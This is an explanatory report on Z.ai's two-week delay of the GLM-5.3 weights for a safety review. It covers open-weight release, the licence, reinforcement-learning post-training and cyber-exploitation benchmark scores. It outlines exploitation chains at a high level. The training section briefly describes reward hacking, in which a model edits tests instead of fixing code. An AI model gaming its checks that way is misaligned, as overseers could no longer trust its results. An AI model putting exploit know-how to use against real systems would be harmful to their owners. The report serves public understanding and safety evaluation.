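# Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights for a safety review

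## Who is Z.ai, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a large language model built mainly for programming, but held back its weights, the numbers anyone would need to run the model without Z.ai. Z.ai said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights went up on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), published the next day by the German site KIberblick.

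### What a download hands over

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and a comparatively small program then combines them with the user's text to compute a reply. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, has 753 billion weights in 1.51 terabytes of files, or two bytes per weight. Z.ai's own count is 744 billion. Nobody can find a rule by reading the list, or remove a particular skill by simply deleting the numbers that hold it and leaving the rest.

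Most people use a model without handling its weights. They send text through the maker's website or programming interface to the company's servers, which run the model and return a reply. The company can see each request, refuse some of them, close accounts, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version without asking anyone. A closed model is available only in this way, through its maker or partners the maker has chosen. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the licence restricts how they may be used.

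Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, without the maker's servers. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model as it worked, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring happen on Z.ai's machines, so a private copy runs without them unless its owner adds something similar. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Z.ai's public repository for the earlier models, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, points users to two software packages for further training, one of which Z.ai's own team uses.

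Hardware limits who can run the model, but there are ways around this. KIberblick put the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory and called the hurdle brutal. That figure implies compressing the model to a little over two bits per weight, compared with sixteen in the full GLM-5.2, and such compression probably reduces quality. An ordinary laptop has far less memory than that, but users can rent a server that has enough. They can also buy access to open-weight models from American firms such as Fireworks, which host the models and set their own rules.

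The larger difference is that the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall it if something goes wrong, whereas the maker of a closed model can correct or withdraw it the same day. Every download of an open-weight model is a complete working copy that its holder can copy again, so taking the files off Hugging Face would not affect copies already downloaded. Z.ai's model card for the new model, *GLM-5.3*, has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, along with 37 versions that other people had compressed and three that they had trained further. The download count overstates the number of users, since one company may fetch the same files many times, but Z.ai still has no way to recall every copy. In a post at the launch, reported by Axios, the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Releasing a better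 version later would not replace the old copies either, so the maker has to finish any checks or changes to the weights themselves before release.

### The company

Z.ai started in Beijing in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University, built on research by the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its Chinese name is Zhipu, and many reports still call it Zhipu AI, although it adopted the name Z.ai abroad in July 2025. Zixuan Li, the company's product director, said in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, a 2025 podcast interview, that it first worked on AMiner, a tool for finding scholars and their papers, and turned to language models in 2020. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, dates the first GLM (General Language Model) to March 2021, about 20 months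 before ChatGPT. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. Caixin Global (2026) put its value that morning at about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion). The offering raised roughly HK$4.35 billion and was the world's first by a developer of large AI models, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised on it. In July, Z.ai sold new shares for HK$31.41 billion, about seven times as much, in a sale on which Linklaters (2026) also advised.

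Z.ai earns money in two ways, according to Bansal's (2026) analysis for S&P Global. Its on-premises business installs models in clients' own data centres, and its cloud business sells access to models by subscription or by use. On-premises work supplied 73.7% of revenue in 2025 but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The share fell mainly because cloud revenue grew from 29.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825.2 million a year later, while on-premises revenue fell from 161.8 million to 128.7 million. Lambert, writing on the day of the GLM-5.3 launch, still credited the company's growth to on-premises deployment, which does not fit these accounts. Z.ai lost about 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million.

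Most of Z.ai's income therefore comes from renting out access to models that it also gives away. Li told ChinaTalk that customers often ask what the paid service offers when they could run the open version themselves. Li said it offers better engineering, above all faster replies, and a subscription for programmers so they don't have to count the cost of each request.

Li said Z.ai releases its weights partly to contribute to research, but the commercial reason was to reach foreign customers. Many American companies will not send their data to a Chinese firm's servers, so they will try a GLM model only if they can run it through an American host or on their own chips. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024. It changed course after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, became famous for releasing its R1 model openly, which persuaded Z.ai that a company could give away a model and still earn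 money from services around it. Li said that the United States supplied half of the company's overseas revenue, and that Chinese business customers also pay attention to how a model is doing abroad. These remarks come from an executive with a product to sell, and they predate GLM-5.3. But the *Interim Results Announcement* repeats part of the reasoning a year later, calling the wide distribution that comes with open source a "prerequisite" for learning how models perform on real tasks.

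Holding back weights therefore has a downside for Z.ai. As a small example, Lambert writes of waiting for the GLM-5.3 weights before testing the model at length, because Lambert tends to use open-weight models through American hosts.

### How Z.ai used to release models

Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026. It had 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, the company's flagship of the previous summer, and its two updates stayed the same size. GLM-5.1 reached subscribers in late March, and Z.ai published its weights on April 7. GLM-5.2 reached subscribers on June 13, and Willison noted that its weights followed on June 16 under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, alter and resell the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice. The model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, advertised "no regional limits".

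Three days was a long wait compared with what Li had described in 2025. Asked how long Z.ai took to release a model after finishing it, Li answered, "We open source it within a few hours." The company ran its own evaluations and then published the model without first sending it to outside evaluators.

Outside testing of GLM-5.2 came after its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, finished assessing it on July 8, three weeks after the weights became available to download. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that it was about as skilled at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released in February. If CAISI had found something alarming, Z.ai could have changed its own service and its next model, but not the copies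 people had already downloaded.

Z.ai had also given subscribers GLM-5.1 at least a week before releasing its weights to the public, so the stated reason for the GLM-5.3 delay was a sharper break with the past than its length. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that to their knowledge it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. This leaves open whether a developer had earlier delayed a model for the same reason without saying so.

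### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Z.ai's reason for the delay rests on the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Writing the exploit can take more work than finding the vulnerability.

Suppose a program sets aside room for a 64-character name but never checks the length of its input. Someone who sends it 5,000 characters will probably crash it, which proves that the flaw exists but doesn't give them control of the machine. To take control, they must work out where each part of the overlong name lands in memory and use it to redirect the program. They must also get past modern defences that randomise memory addresses and prevent data from being run as code. Often they then need another flaw to break out of the isolated environment in which the program runs.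 Security specialists call this sequence, from the flaw to control of the target, the exploitation chain. If one step fails, the attacker may be able to do no more than crash the program.

The crash is often enough for someone defending the software, because the maintainers can use it to find and repair the flaw. An attacker who wants to steal data or take over a machine usually needs the rest of the chain.

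Benchmarks measure finding flaws and building exploits separately. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, tests whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities in real code. ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, scores how far a model gets in building an exploit. Based on Z.ai's figures, KIberblick judged GLM-5.3 first-rate at finding flaws but weaker than the best closed models at writing the finished attack. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's biggest improvements over GLM-5.2 were in the later stages of the chain. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, went further. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count it among the models that can build exploits "end-to-end", meaning the whole chain without human help, and object that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards.

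Compounding errors help to explain why ability can rise so steeply at the far end of the chain. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* likens security work to completing a twenty-step causal chain without a break. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ends the attempt, it completes about 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Real attempts are more forgiving, since a model can notice that a step has failed and try another way. But a fairly modest gain in reliability at each step can still separate a model that mostly finds flaws from one that can also use them.

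GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. Developers first build a base model by training it to predict enormous quantities of text. They then post-train it, now largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software checks the results, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, the June model, so anyone already equipped to run GLM-5.2 could run the more capable GLM-5.3 as soon as Z.ai released its weights.

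## What did Z.ai announce, hold back and release in August 2026?

All subscribers to Z.ai's GLM Coding Plan for programmers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, Friday, August 14. Z.ai also added the model to its programming tool, ZCode, and its productivity tool, AutoClaw. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) reported the announcement that afternoon and listed outside coding tools offering early access, including Trae, Qoder and OpenCode. Z.ai reset every subscriber's usage allowance at 1 p.m., so they all had a full quota for the new model.

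The launch did not include the model's weights or the API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. Z.ai promised to open the API soon and to release the weights within two weeks, once it had finished its safety work.

Some reports of that day describe a much narrower launch. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote a post on X in which Z.ai said it would first share access with a select group of launch partners and widen it later "through a consistent and responsible process". Axios describes a tiered programme that gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments. These accounts seem to conflict with the fact that every subscriber could already use the model. Most likely, the restriction covered only some of the model's capabilities. Baptista and Chen also report that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for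 verified users, under a scheme it called "trusted access". On this reading, subscribers got GLM-5.3 with Z.ai's filters, and the partners got the functions that those filters blocked.

The public could still use GLM-5.3 while Z.ai held back the weights for testing. Thousands of people may have done so, but on Z.ai's servers, where the company kept control of the model.

### When the API and the weights arrived

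Sources give different dates for the API. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) mentions only the Coding Plan as a way to use the model on August 14. iFeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site, reported on the morning of August 19, Beijing time, that Z.ai had announced the opening of the API at GLM-5.2's price. In Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*, the GLM-5.3 entry is dated August 18.

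The release notes are probably right about the API, and the one-day gap may be due to time zones or to a news site reporting the opening the next morning. The notes do not seem to count subscriber-only access as a release, since they date GLM-5.2 to the day its weights came out, three days after subscribers got it. For GLM-5.3, the API opening is the only known event around August 18. Developers outside the Coding Plan therefore waited about four days for the model and ten more days for the weights.

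The release date of the weights is better documented, although two reports disagree with the rest. Z.ai's announcements put the release on August 28, two weeks after August 14, and iFeng Tech gave the same date in its August 19 report. ITHome (2026), another Chinese technology site, reported on August 29 that Z.ai had announced the release the evening before. KIberblick wrote that the announced date had passed before Z.ai released the weights, but this looks like a slip, since its article also ends by saying that the company delivered as announced.

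The Italian company noze (2026), by contrast, claimed that the weights arrived on August 25, three days early. That may be when Z.ai created the Hugging Face page, since the site lets owners upload files privately and publish them later. KIberblick dates the first compressed versions by other developers to August 28, and these usually appear within hours of a well-known model's release. August 28 is the better-supported date, which means the delay lasted exactly as long as Z.ai had said it would.

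### Reasons and conditions

Z.ai said it delayed the weights because the model was skilled at attacking software. On the model card, it wrote that as it scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company must have expected some improvement. It may not have expected so large an improvement, or one that extended so far into building attacks.

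Z.ai made the release conditional on completing its security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards, a step it called hardening. According to DoNews's report of the Chinese announcement, the hardening was meant to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. The phrase "as far as possible" commits Z.ai to making an effort but sets no minimum, so it is compatible with a large reduction in the model's ability to attack or with almost none.

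When Z.ai made the release conditional on a safety review, it also promised the weights within two weeks. Five days into the review, it named the release date. If a review can really stop a release, its end date should depend on what the testers find, and a company cannot know at the start that it will be satisfied within two weeks. The reports of the launch don't cover what would have happened if the assessment had gone badly.

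The fixed period may have an innocent explanation. Z.ai may already have done most of the testing and needed the two weeks to fix known problems. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the company had worked with more than ten security teams on real code since GLM-5.2. Developers and customers also want a date, and a company can announce one while still intending to delay the release if something goes wrong. But a fixed period is weaker evidence of caution than a published standard. When the weights came out, Z.ai's Zixuan Li again described the review by its length. According to ITHome, Li said Z.ai had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

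### What Z.ai did not publish

There appears to be no public safety report on GLM-5.3, and no technical note on what happened during the two weeks. The model card contains benchmark results, instructions for running the model and a request to cite the GLM-5 technical report, but no section on safety. The GLM-5 report dates from February 2026, so it cannot describe the August review.

Four things are missing that an outsider would need in order to judge the review:

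- the criteria, meaning which tests the model had to pass and with what score
- the name of the person or body that approved the release, and whether anyone outside Z.ai could have objected
- what the security partners found when they examined the model
- what Z.ai changed in the weights between August 14 and August 28, if it changed anything

The third item is easy to miss because Z.ai did publish findings from work with security partners. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several of them, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security teams such as Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and DarkNavy. The article calls their work red-teaming and reports that it found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking the model itself, for example by trying to talk it into helping with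 a crime. Here the partners used the model to find flaws in other people's software. The result is evidence of how capable the model is, but it is little help in judging how well its safeguards hold up. The work also took place before the launch, so it cannot be the result of the two-week review.

It is also unclear whether these were the teams that took part in the review. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, but Reuters and Axios did not name any partners when they described the review at the launch.

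The benchmark scores on the card are identical to those that Baptista and Chen reported on August 14. Z.ai said it aimed to limit the model's ability to attack, which might have lowered its scores for building exploits between the launch and the release. One score counts the tasks completed in a single run, 105 under the shorter time limit and 130 under the longer one. Language models' results vary from run to run, so a new test would be very unlikely to produce the same two numbers, even on unchanged weights. Z.ai almost certainly copied the launch figures onto the card. If so, the scores describe the model before the review ended, and the company has published no measurement of what the hardening did.

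The footnotes to the same table show that Z.ai can document its work in detail. They give the version of the testing software, the sampling settings, the time limits and the websites the model could reach during the security tests. noze praised the footnotes for letting a third party repeat or contest the results. No third party can do that with the safety review. KIberblick, which was fairly relaxed about the release, concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved.

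Z.ai said its trusted-access scheme would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, and two weeks later it released the weights to everyone. If the public weights can perform those functions, the scheme restricts only people who use Z.ai's own service. Otherwise, Z.ai must have removed or suppressed something, and a description of that change would be among the most useful things it could publish.

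Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of the prompts that got past the safeguards or details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But Z.ai could have published how many harmful requests the model refused before and after the hardening, or a second set of exploit scores, without helping attackers much.

### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, two days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. *New Released*, in an entry dated August 26, lists Flash as having 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion at each step of writing a reply. IntuitionLabs, a software company that compared the two models, lists 744 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5.3. Using fewer parameters at each step reduces the computing needed for each reply, and Z.ai charges about one-ninth as much for Flash as for GLM-5.3.

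Z.ai published the Flash weights roughly at launch, under the standard MIT licence. KIberblick dates their availability to August 27. Z.ai announced no review period for Flash, even though it was still reviewing the larger model.

IntuitionLabs reports that Flash has an entirely new base model, rather than being a cut-down copy of GLM-5.3, and can take in images and video. The results of a review of GLM-5.3 would therefore not automatically apply to it. Z.ai may have tested Flash privately and found nothing worrying, or it may have judged the model too weak at hacking to need a delay. The release notes would fit the second explanation, since they present Flash as a tool for visual interfaces, office documents and financial research, and make no claim about cybersecurity. The same page advertises "emergent cybersecurity capabilities" for GLM-5.3.

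If Z.ai did make such a judgement, it must have some idea of how capable a model has to be before its weights need extra review, but it has not made that threshold public. It may instead have delayed GLM-5.3 as a one-off decision, with no general rule. The August releases do not show which is true, which matters for how it will handle its next model.

If Flash turned out to be good at attacks, that would matter because more people have it. According to noze, Flash had 441,348 downloads on Hugging Face by September 2, compared with 94,403 for GLM-5.3. Flash had been out slightly longer, but most of the gap is probably because far more people have hardware that can run it.

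### The licence

SiliconANGLE reported on launch day that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 under an open-source licence. Z.ai instead wrote a new, slightly stricter licence for the weights. It follows the MIT licence of GLM-5.2 almost word for word, but adds one condition.

According to noze, the text keeps the MIT licence's broad permissions and expressly allows people to run the model, fine-tune it (train it further) and build other models from it. These rights cover the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training the model.

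The added condition applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and that, together with their affiliates, have taken in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Running such a business means letting other people run or fine-tune models with meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before they make any commercial use of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

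Companies of any size are exempt if they build the model into a particular feature of a product for end users, such as a help function in an accounting program, or if they only pass requests along to models that someone else hosts. A large bank that runs GLM-5.3 for its own staff would not need a review either, because it does not sell access to models. The condition is aimed at the big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Specialist hosts like Fireworks are probably well below the threshold.

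Li described the condition more narrowly than the licence does. According to ITHome, Li said an organisation above the threshold needed a review only if it wanted to offer GLM-5.3 itself as a service to others. According to noze and KIberblick, the licence requires a company that meets both tests to undergo the review before any commercial use. A cloud company that wanted GLM-5.3 only for its own programmers could therefore need Z.ai's approval under the licence but not under Li's summary.

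The condition also means that GLM-5.3 is not strictly open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition, does not allow a licence to make some users ask for permission. noze makes this point but adds that the licence works just like MIT for almost everyone else, and KIberblick tells its readers that the clause does not affect them in practice.

The clause is an odd security measure because it targets large cloud companies, which know who their customers are and can monitor what they do. An attacker who wants to avoid notice is therefore less likely to use one. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 to a private server faces no review, and a criminal would ignore a licence anyway. The best argument for the clause is that a large cloud company could offer the model to millions of users at once, and Z.ai might reasonably want to check that the company screens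 their requests.

The clause also suits Z.ai commercially. A cloud company with cheaper computing could undercut the service from which Z.ai earns most of its money. Because Z.ai alone decides what the review involves, it could use the review to delay such a competitor or bargain with it. This does not prove that Z.ai wrote the clause for commercial reasons, and it could have had both safety and business in mind. But the licence does not state what a cloud company would have to show to pass, which leaves outsiders in much the same position as with Z.ai's review of its own model.

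## How did the model become good at exploiting software, and by how much?

"Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," Z.ai wrote in a launch post that Lambert quotes. Any skill at exploiting software that the model gained between June and August therefore came from its post-training tasks and how Z.ai rewarded its attempts at them.

### The practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are simulated workspaces with files, tools, a task and a grader that scores the result. Z.ai used more environments than it had for GLM-5.2, made them more varied and devoted more computing power to them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model received a machine-learning engineer's workspace and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse. Constellation Research quotes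 Z.ai as wanting tasks that looked less like coding exercises and more like "real units of expert work".

Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) build them. For some tasks, the agents also built the reward signal. This saves a lot of labour, but a faulty grader can spoil the training. For instance, if a grader only runs a set of tests, the model may learn to edit the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking.

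To guard against bad graders, Z.ai had a separate agent check that each task was solvable before scoring any attempts. The company built each grader without giving it the reference solution, and accepted its verdicts only if it passed a correct solution and failed a workspace that the model had left untouched or unfinished. This check would catch a grader that passes everything or nothing, but not necessarily one that a model could fool by cheating. Z.ai says it studied reward hacking separately for that reason.

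According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately added training data and environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, although it has not disclosed the data. Security suits this kind of training because a computer can check many of the results automatically, such as whether an input crashes the target program. Lee and Brumley (2026) observe in *ExploitBench* that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks to provide rewards during training, as well as to test finished models.

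### Learning from one attempt at a time

Long tasks create a scheduling problem because one attempt may take minutes and another may take hours. Under a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. Training therefore can't use any attempt in the group until the slowest one has finished.

Developers can avoid leaving processors idle by running practice and training at the same time, which they call asynchronous training. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, describes a system for this that the company had built by February. But asynchronous training keeps changing the model while an attempt is under way, so by the time a slow group of attempts is complete, much of it comes from outdated versions of the model. Learning from that material can make training unstable.

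*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes the training method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 and, according to DeepLearning.AI, again for GLM-5.3. Hou and Li developed it as interns at Z.ai. The model attempts each task only once, and training uses that attempt as soon as it ends.

With no group to compare against, training compares each attempt's result with estimates from a second network, the value model, which predicts at each point how well the attempt is likely to turn out. If the value model gives an attempt a 30% chance of success and it succeeds, the result beats the estimate by 0.7, so training strongly reinforces what the model did. If the estimate had been 90%, the result would beat it by only 0.1 and little would change. The real calculation blends estimates from many points along the way, so training can also credit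 particular steps. If the estimate jumps after the model works out how to read a protected part of memory, that step gets much of the credit.

The method depends on good estimates, so Hou and colleagues update the value model twice for every update of the main model. They also skip text that tools return, so the model is not rewarded or penalized for words it did not write.

To deal with outdated attempts, they divide the probability that the current model gives each token (a word or part of a word) by the probability the token had when the model wrote it. In their coding experiments, they ignored any token whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 4. For example, a token that has gone from 10% to 30% has a ratio of 3 and still counts, but one that has gone from 10% to 45% has a ratio of 4.5 and is ignored.

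Hou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the model's success rate rose from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same filter on outdated tokens. Standard GRPO broke down after about 160 training steps, while the new method stayed stable for about a thousand.

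An advantage of 2.8 points on a small model is modest, and none of the tests involved security. The stability probably matters more, because it lets a developer train for longer on long tasks. Other researchers can't easily check how much the method contributes at Z.ai's scale. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), a later paper that tries to improve on the method, notes that the value model and the process for building it are not public.

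Z.ai also splits the record of a very long attempt into shorter, condensed segments, so the model can learn from tasks that would otherwise be too long to train on.

### What the three security tests measure

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets a model run commands and edit files. According to the model card, Z.ai set the model to its highest reasoning effort and kept it from looking up the answers by disabling web search and blocking all but a few sites needed to install basic tools.

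**CyberGym** tests models on 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found the flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs. The model succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw in a way that an error-detection tool can detect. It does not have to exploit the resulting crash.

CyberGym scores depend heavily on how much information the model starts with. noze, citing the CyberGym paper, reports that one agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 3.45% of the tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai does not state which of the four information levels it used. It probably used Level 1, the second-lowest, as it did when it submitted earlier models to the public leaderboard.

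Z.ai gave the model one attempt at each task and set no time limit. Lee and Brumley put the benchmark's original budget at about 100 rounds and $2 per task, so Z.ai's conditions were much more generous.

**ExploitBench** tests the model on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the code that fixed it, and has 300 rounds to get as far as it can towards an attack. V8's usual defences stay on.

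Lee and Brumley divide the route to a full attack into 16 capabilities on five levels. The model first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw. Next it must gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain such errors, and then outside it. At the top level, it runs code of its choice. The testing program sets new random challenges at the harder levels, so a model can't pass by claiming success or copying a memory address from an old write-up.

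Z.ai ran each task three times, counted every capability the model showed in any of the runs, and averaged the result over the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore measures its progress through the tasks, not the share of cases in which it broke into the browser engine. Nine of the 16 capabilities belong to the three lower levels, where the attacker is still inside the sandbox. If all 16 count equally, a model that managed those nine on every flaw but never escaped the sandbox would score 56%.

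Z.ai has not published how many of the 41 flaws GLM-5.3 turned into complete attacks. A model can earn a respectable score with few complete attacks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table. But when the American and British government institutes tested it in July, it did not reach the top level on any of the 41 flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI.

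*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. The model must turn these into an attack that runs unauthorised code, and prove that it worked by retrieving a secret value that no legitimate user could read. Partial progress earns no credit. The targets are ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

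To pass a task, a model must retrieve the secret using the intended flaw, but models often use a different one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. An AI judge therefore reads the record of each attempt and rejects those that used a different flaw. Z.ai does not mention the judge in its notes. If Z.ai counted every retrieved secret, its figures are too high by the benchmark's standard, perhaps by a lot. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the earlier GLM-5.1 retrieved 11 secrets, and only 4 counted. Z.ai also used 869 tasks where the paper has 898, without explaining the difference.

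Wang and colleagues switch off several standard defences by default, such as memory address randomisation. When they switched the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. Those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, fell from 157 to 45. Z.ai does not report results for GLM-5.3 with the defences on. If GLM-5.3 lost the same share of its successes as GPT-5.5, about 18 of its 105 successes under the two-hour limit would remain.

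### The scores

The table gives Z.ai's figures for the security tests. The ExploitGym columns show the number and percentage of the 869 tasks solved under each time limit.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 (12%) | 130 (15%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 (3%) | 39 (4%) |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 (4%) | 70 (8%) |
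| Claude Mythos 5 ("Fable 5" in Z.ai's table) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 (21%) | 247 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 (25%) | 293 (34%) |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic row "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while DeepLearning.AI attributes the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that redirect requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The redirected requests include certain cybersecurity requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

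The security scores in Z.ai's column almost certainly belong to Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives its CyberGym score as 83.8%. Both figures match the column. The Decoder also puts Opus 4.8 at 40% on ExploitBench, so a version of Fable 5 that passed its exploit work to Opus 4.8 could hardly have reached 78%. Z.ai probably chose one heading for a table that mostly covers programming, where Fable 5 is the natural comparison. The ExploitGym figures lack a similar cross-check, but they very likely belong to Mythos 5 too.

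The label affects what the comparison means. GLM-5.3 is far behind a model that Anthropic gives only to selected defenders, but on ExploitBench it is ahead of Opus 4.8, which answers requests from the public that Fable 5 classifies as too risky.

GLM-5.3 has the highest CyberGym score in the table, but its lead over Mythos 5 is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 10 of the 1,507 tasks, which means very little. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the standard error of GLM-5.3's 84.5% score is the square root of 0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507, or about 0.9 points. That is larger than the lead, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the Mythos 5 score. Both models attempted the same tasks, so results for each task would allow a more precise comparison, but Z.ai has published only totals.

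Neowin reported a higher score, 85.6%, for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI offers to verified defenders and that Z.ai left out of its table. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another open-weight model, is close behind at 83.3%.

When several models score between 83% and 86% on a test, the test probably no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a similar problem with early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Both models scored so close to the maximum on the first benchmarks that the results hid a large difference in their ability to build exploits, which ExploitBench and ExploitGym later revealed.

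Under the six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the ExploitGym tasks, compared with 28% for Mythos 5 and 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random variation would move GLM-5.3's total by roughly 10 tasks either way, far less than the 117-task gap to Mythos 5. The claim that GLM-5.3 matches the best American models in cybersecurity therefore holds for triggering known flaws but not for building attacks, where it solved about half as many tasks as they did, or fewer.

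GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is much too large to be chance. On CyberGym, it solved about 110 more tasks, a difference of roughly five standard errors. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, and on ExploitGym it solved 3.6 times as many tasks under the two-hour limit and 3.3 times as many under the six-hour limit.

### How comparable are the figures?

Z.ai applied the two-hour limit on ExploitGym to an adjusted time rather than clock time. It adjusted the time each model spent writing to a standard speed for that model, then added the time spent on everything else, such as running programs. It assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3.

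A faster model can therefore do more work within the limit. In two hours of continuous writing, GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 288,000, so Kimi K3 would need nearly six hours to match GLM-5.3's output. Comparing GLM-5.3's two-hour result with Kimi K3's six-hour result removes most of this advantage. GLM-5.3 then leads 105 to 70, a factor of 1.5, compared with almost three in the two-hour column.

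There is a case for counting speed, since it matters to attackers and to defenders racing to repair a flaw. But speed depends partly on who runs the model and on what hardware. DeepLearning.AI lists GLM-5.3 at 90 tokens per second, and a private copy on modest equipment might run far slower. Lee and Brumley therefore limit rounds instead of hours on ExploitBench.

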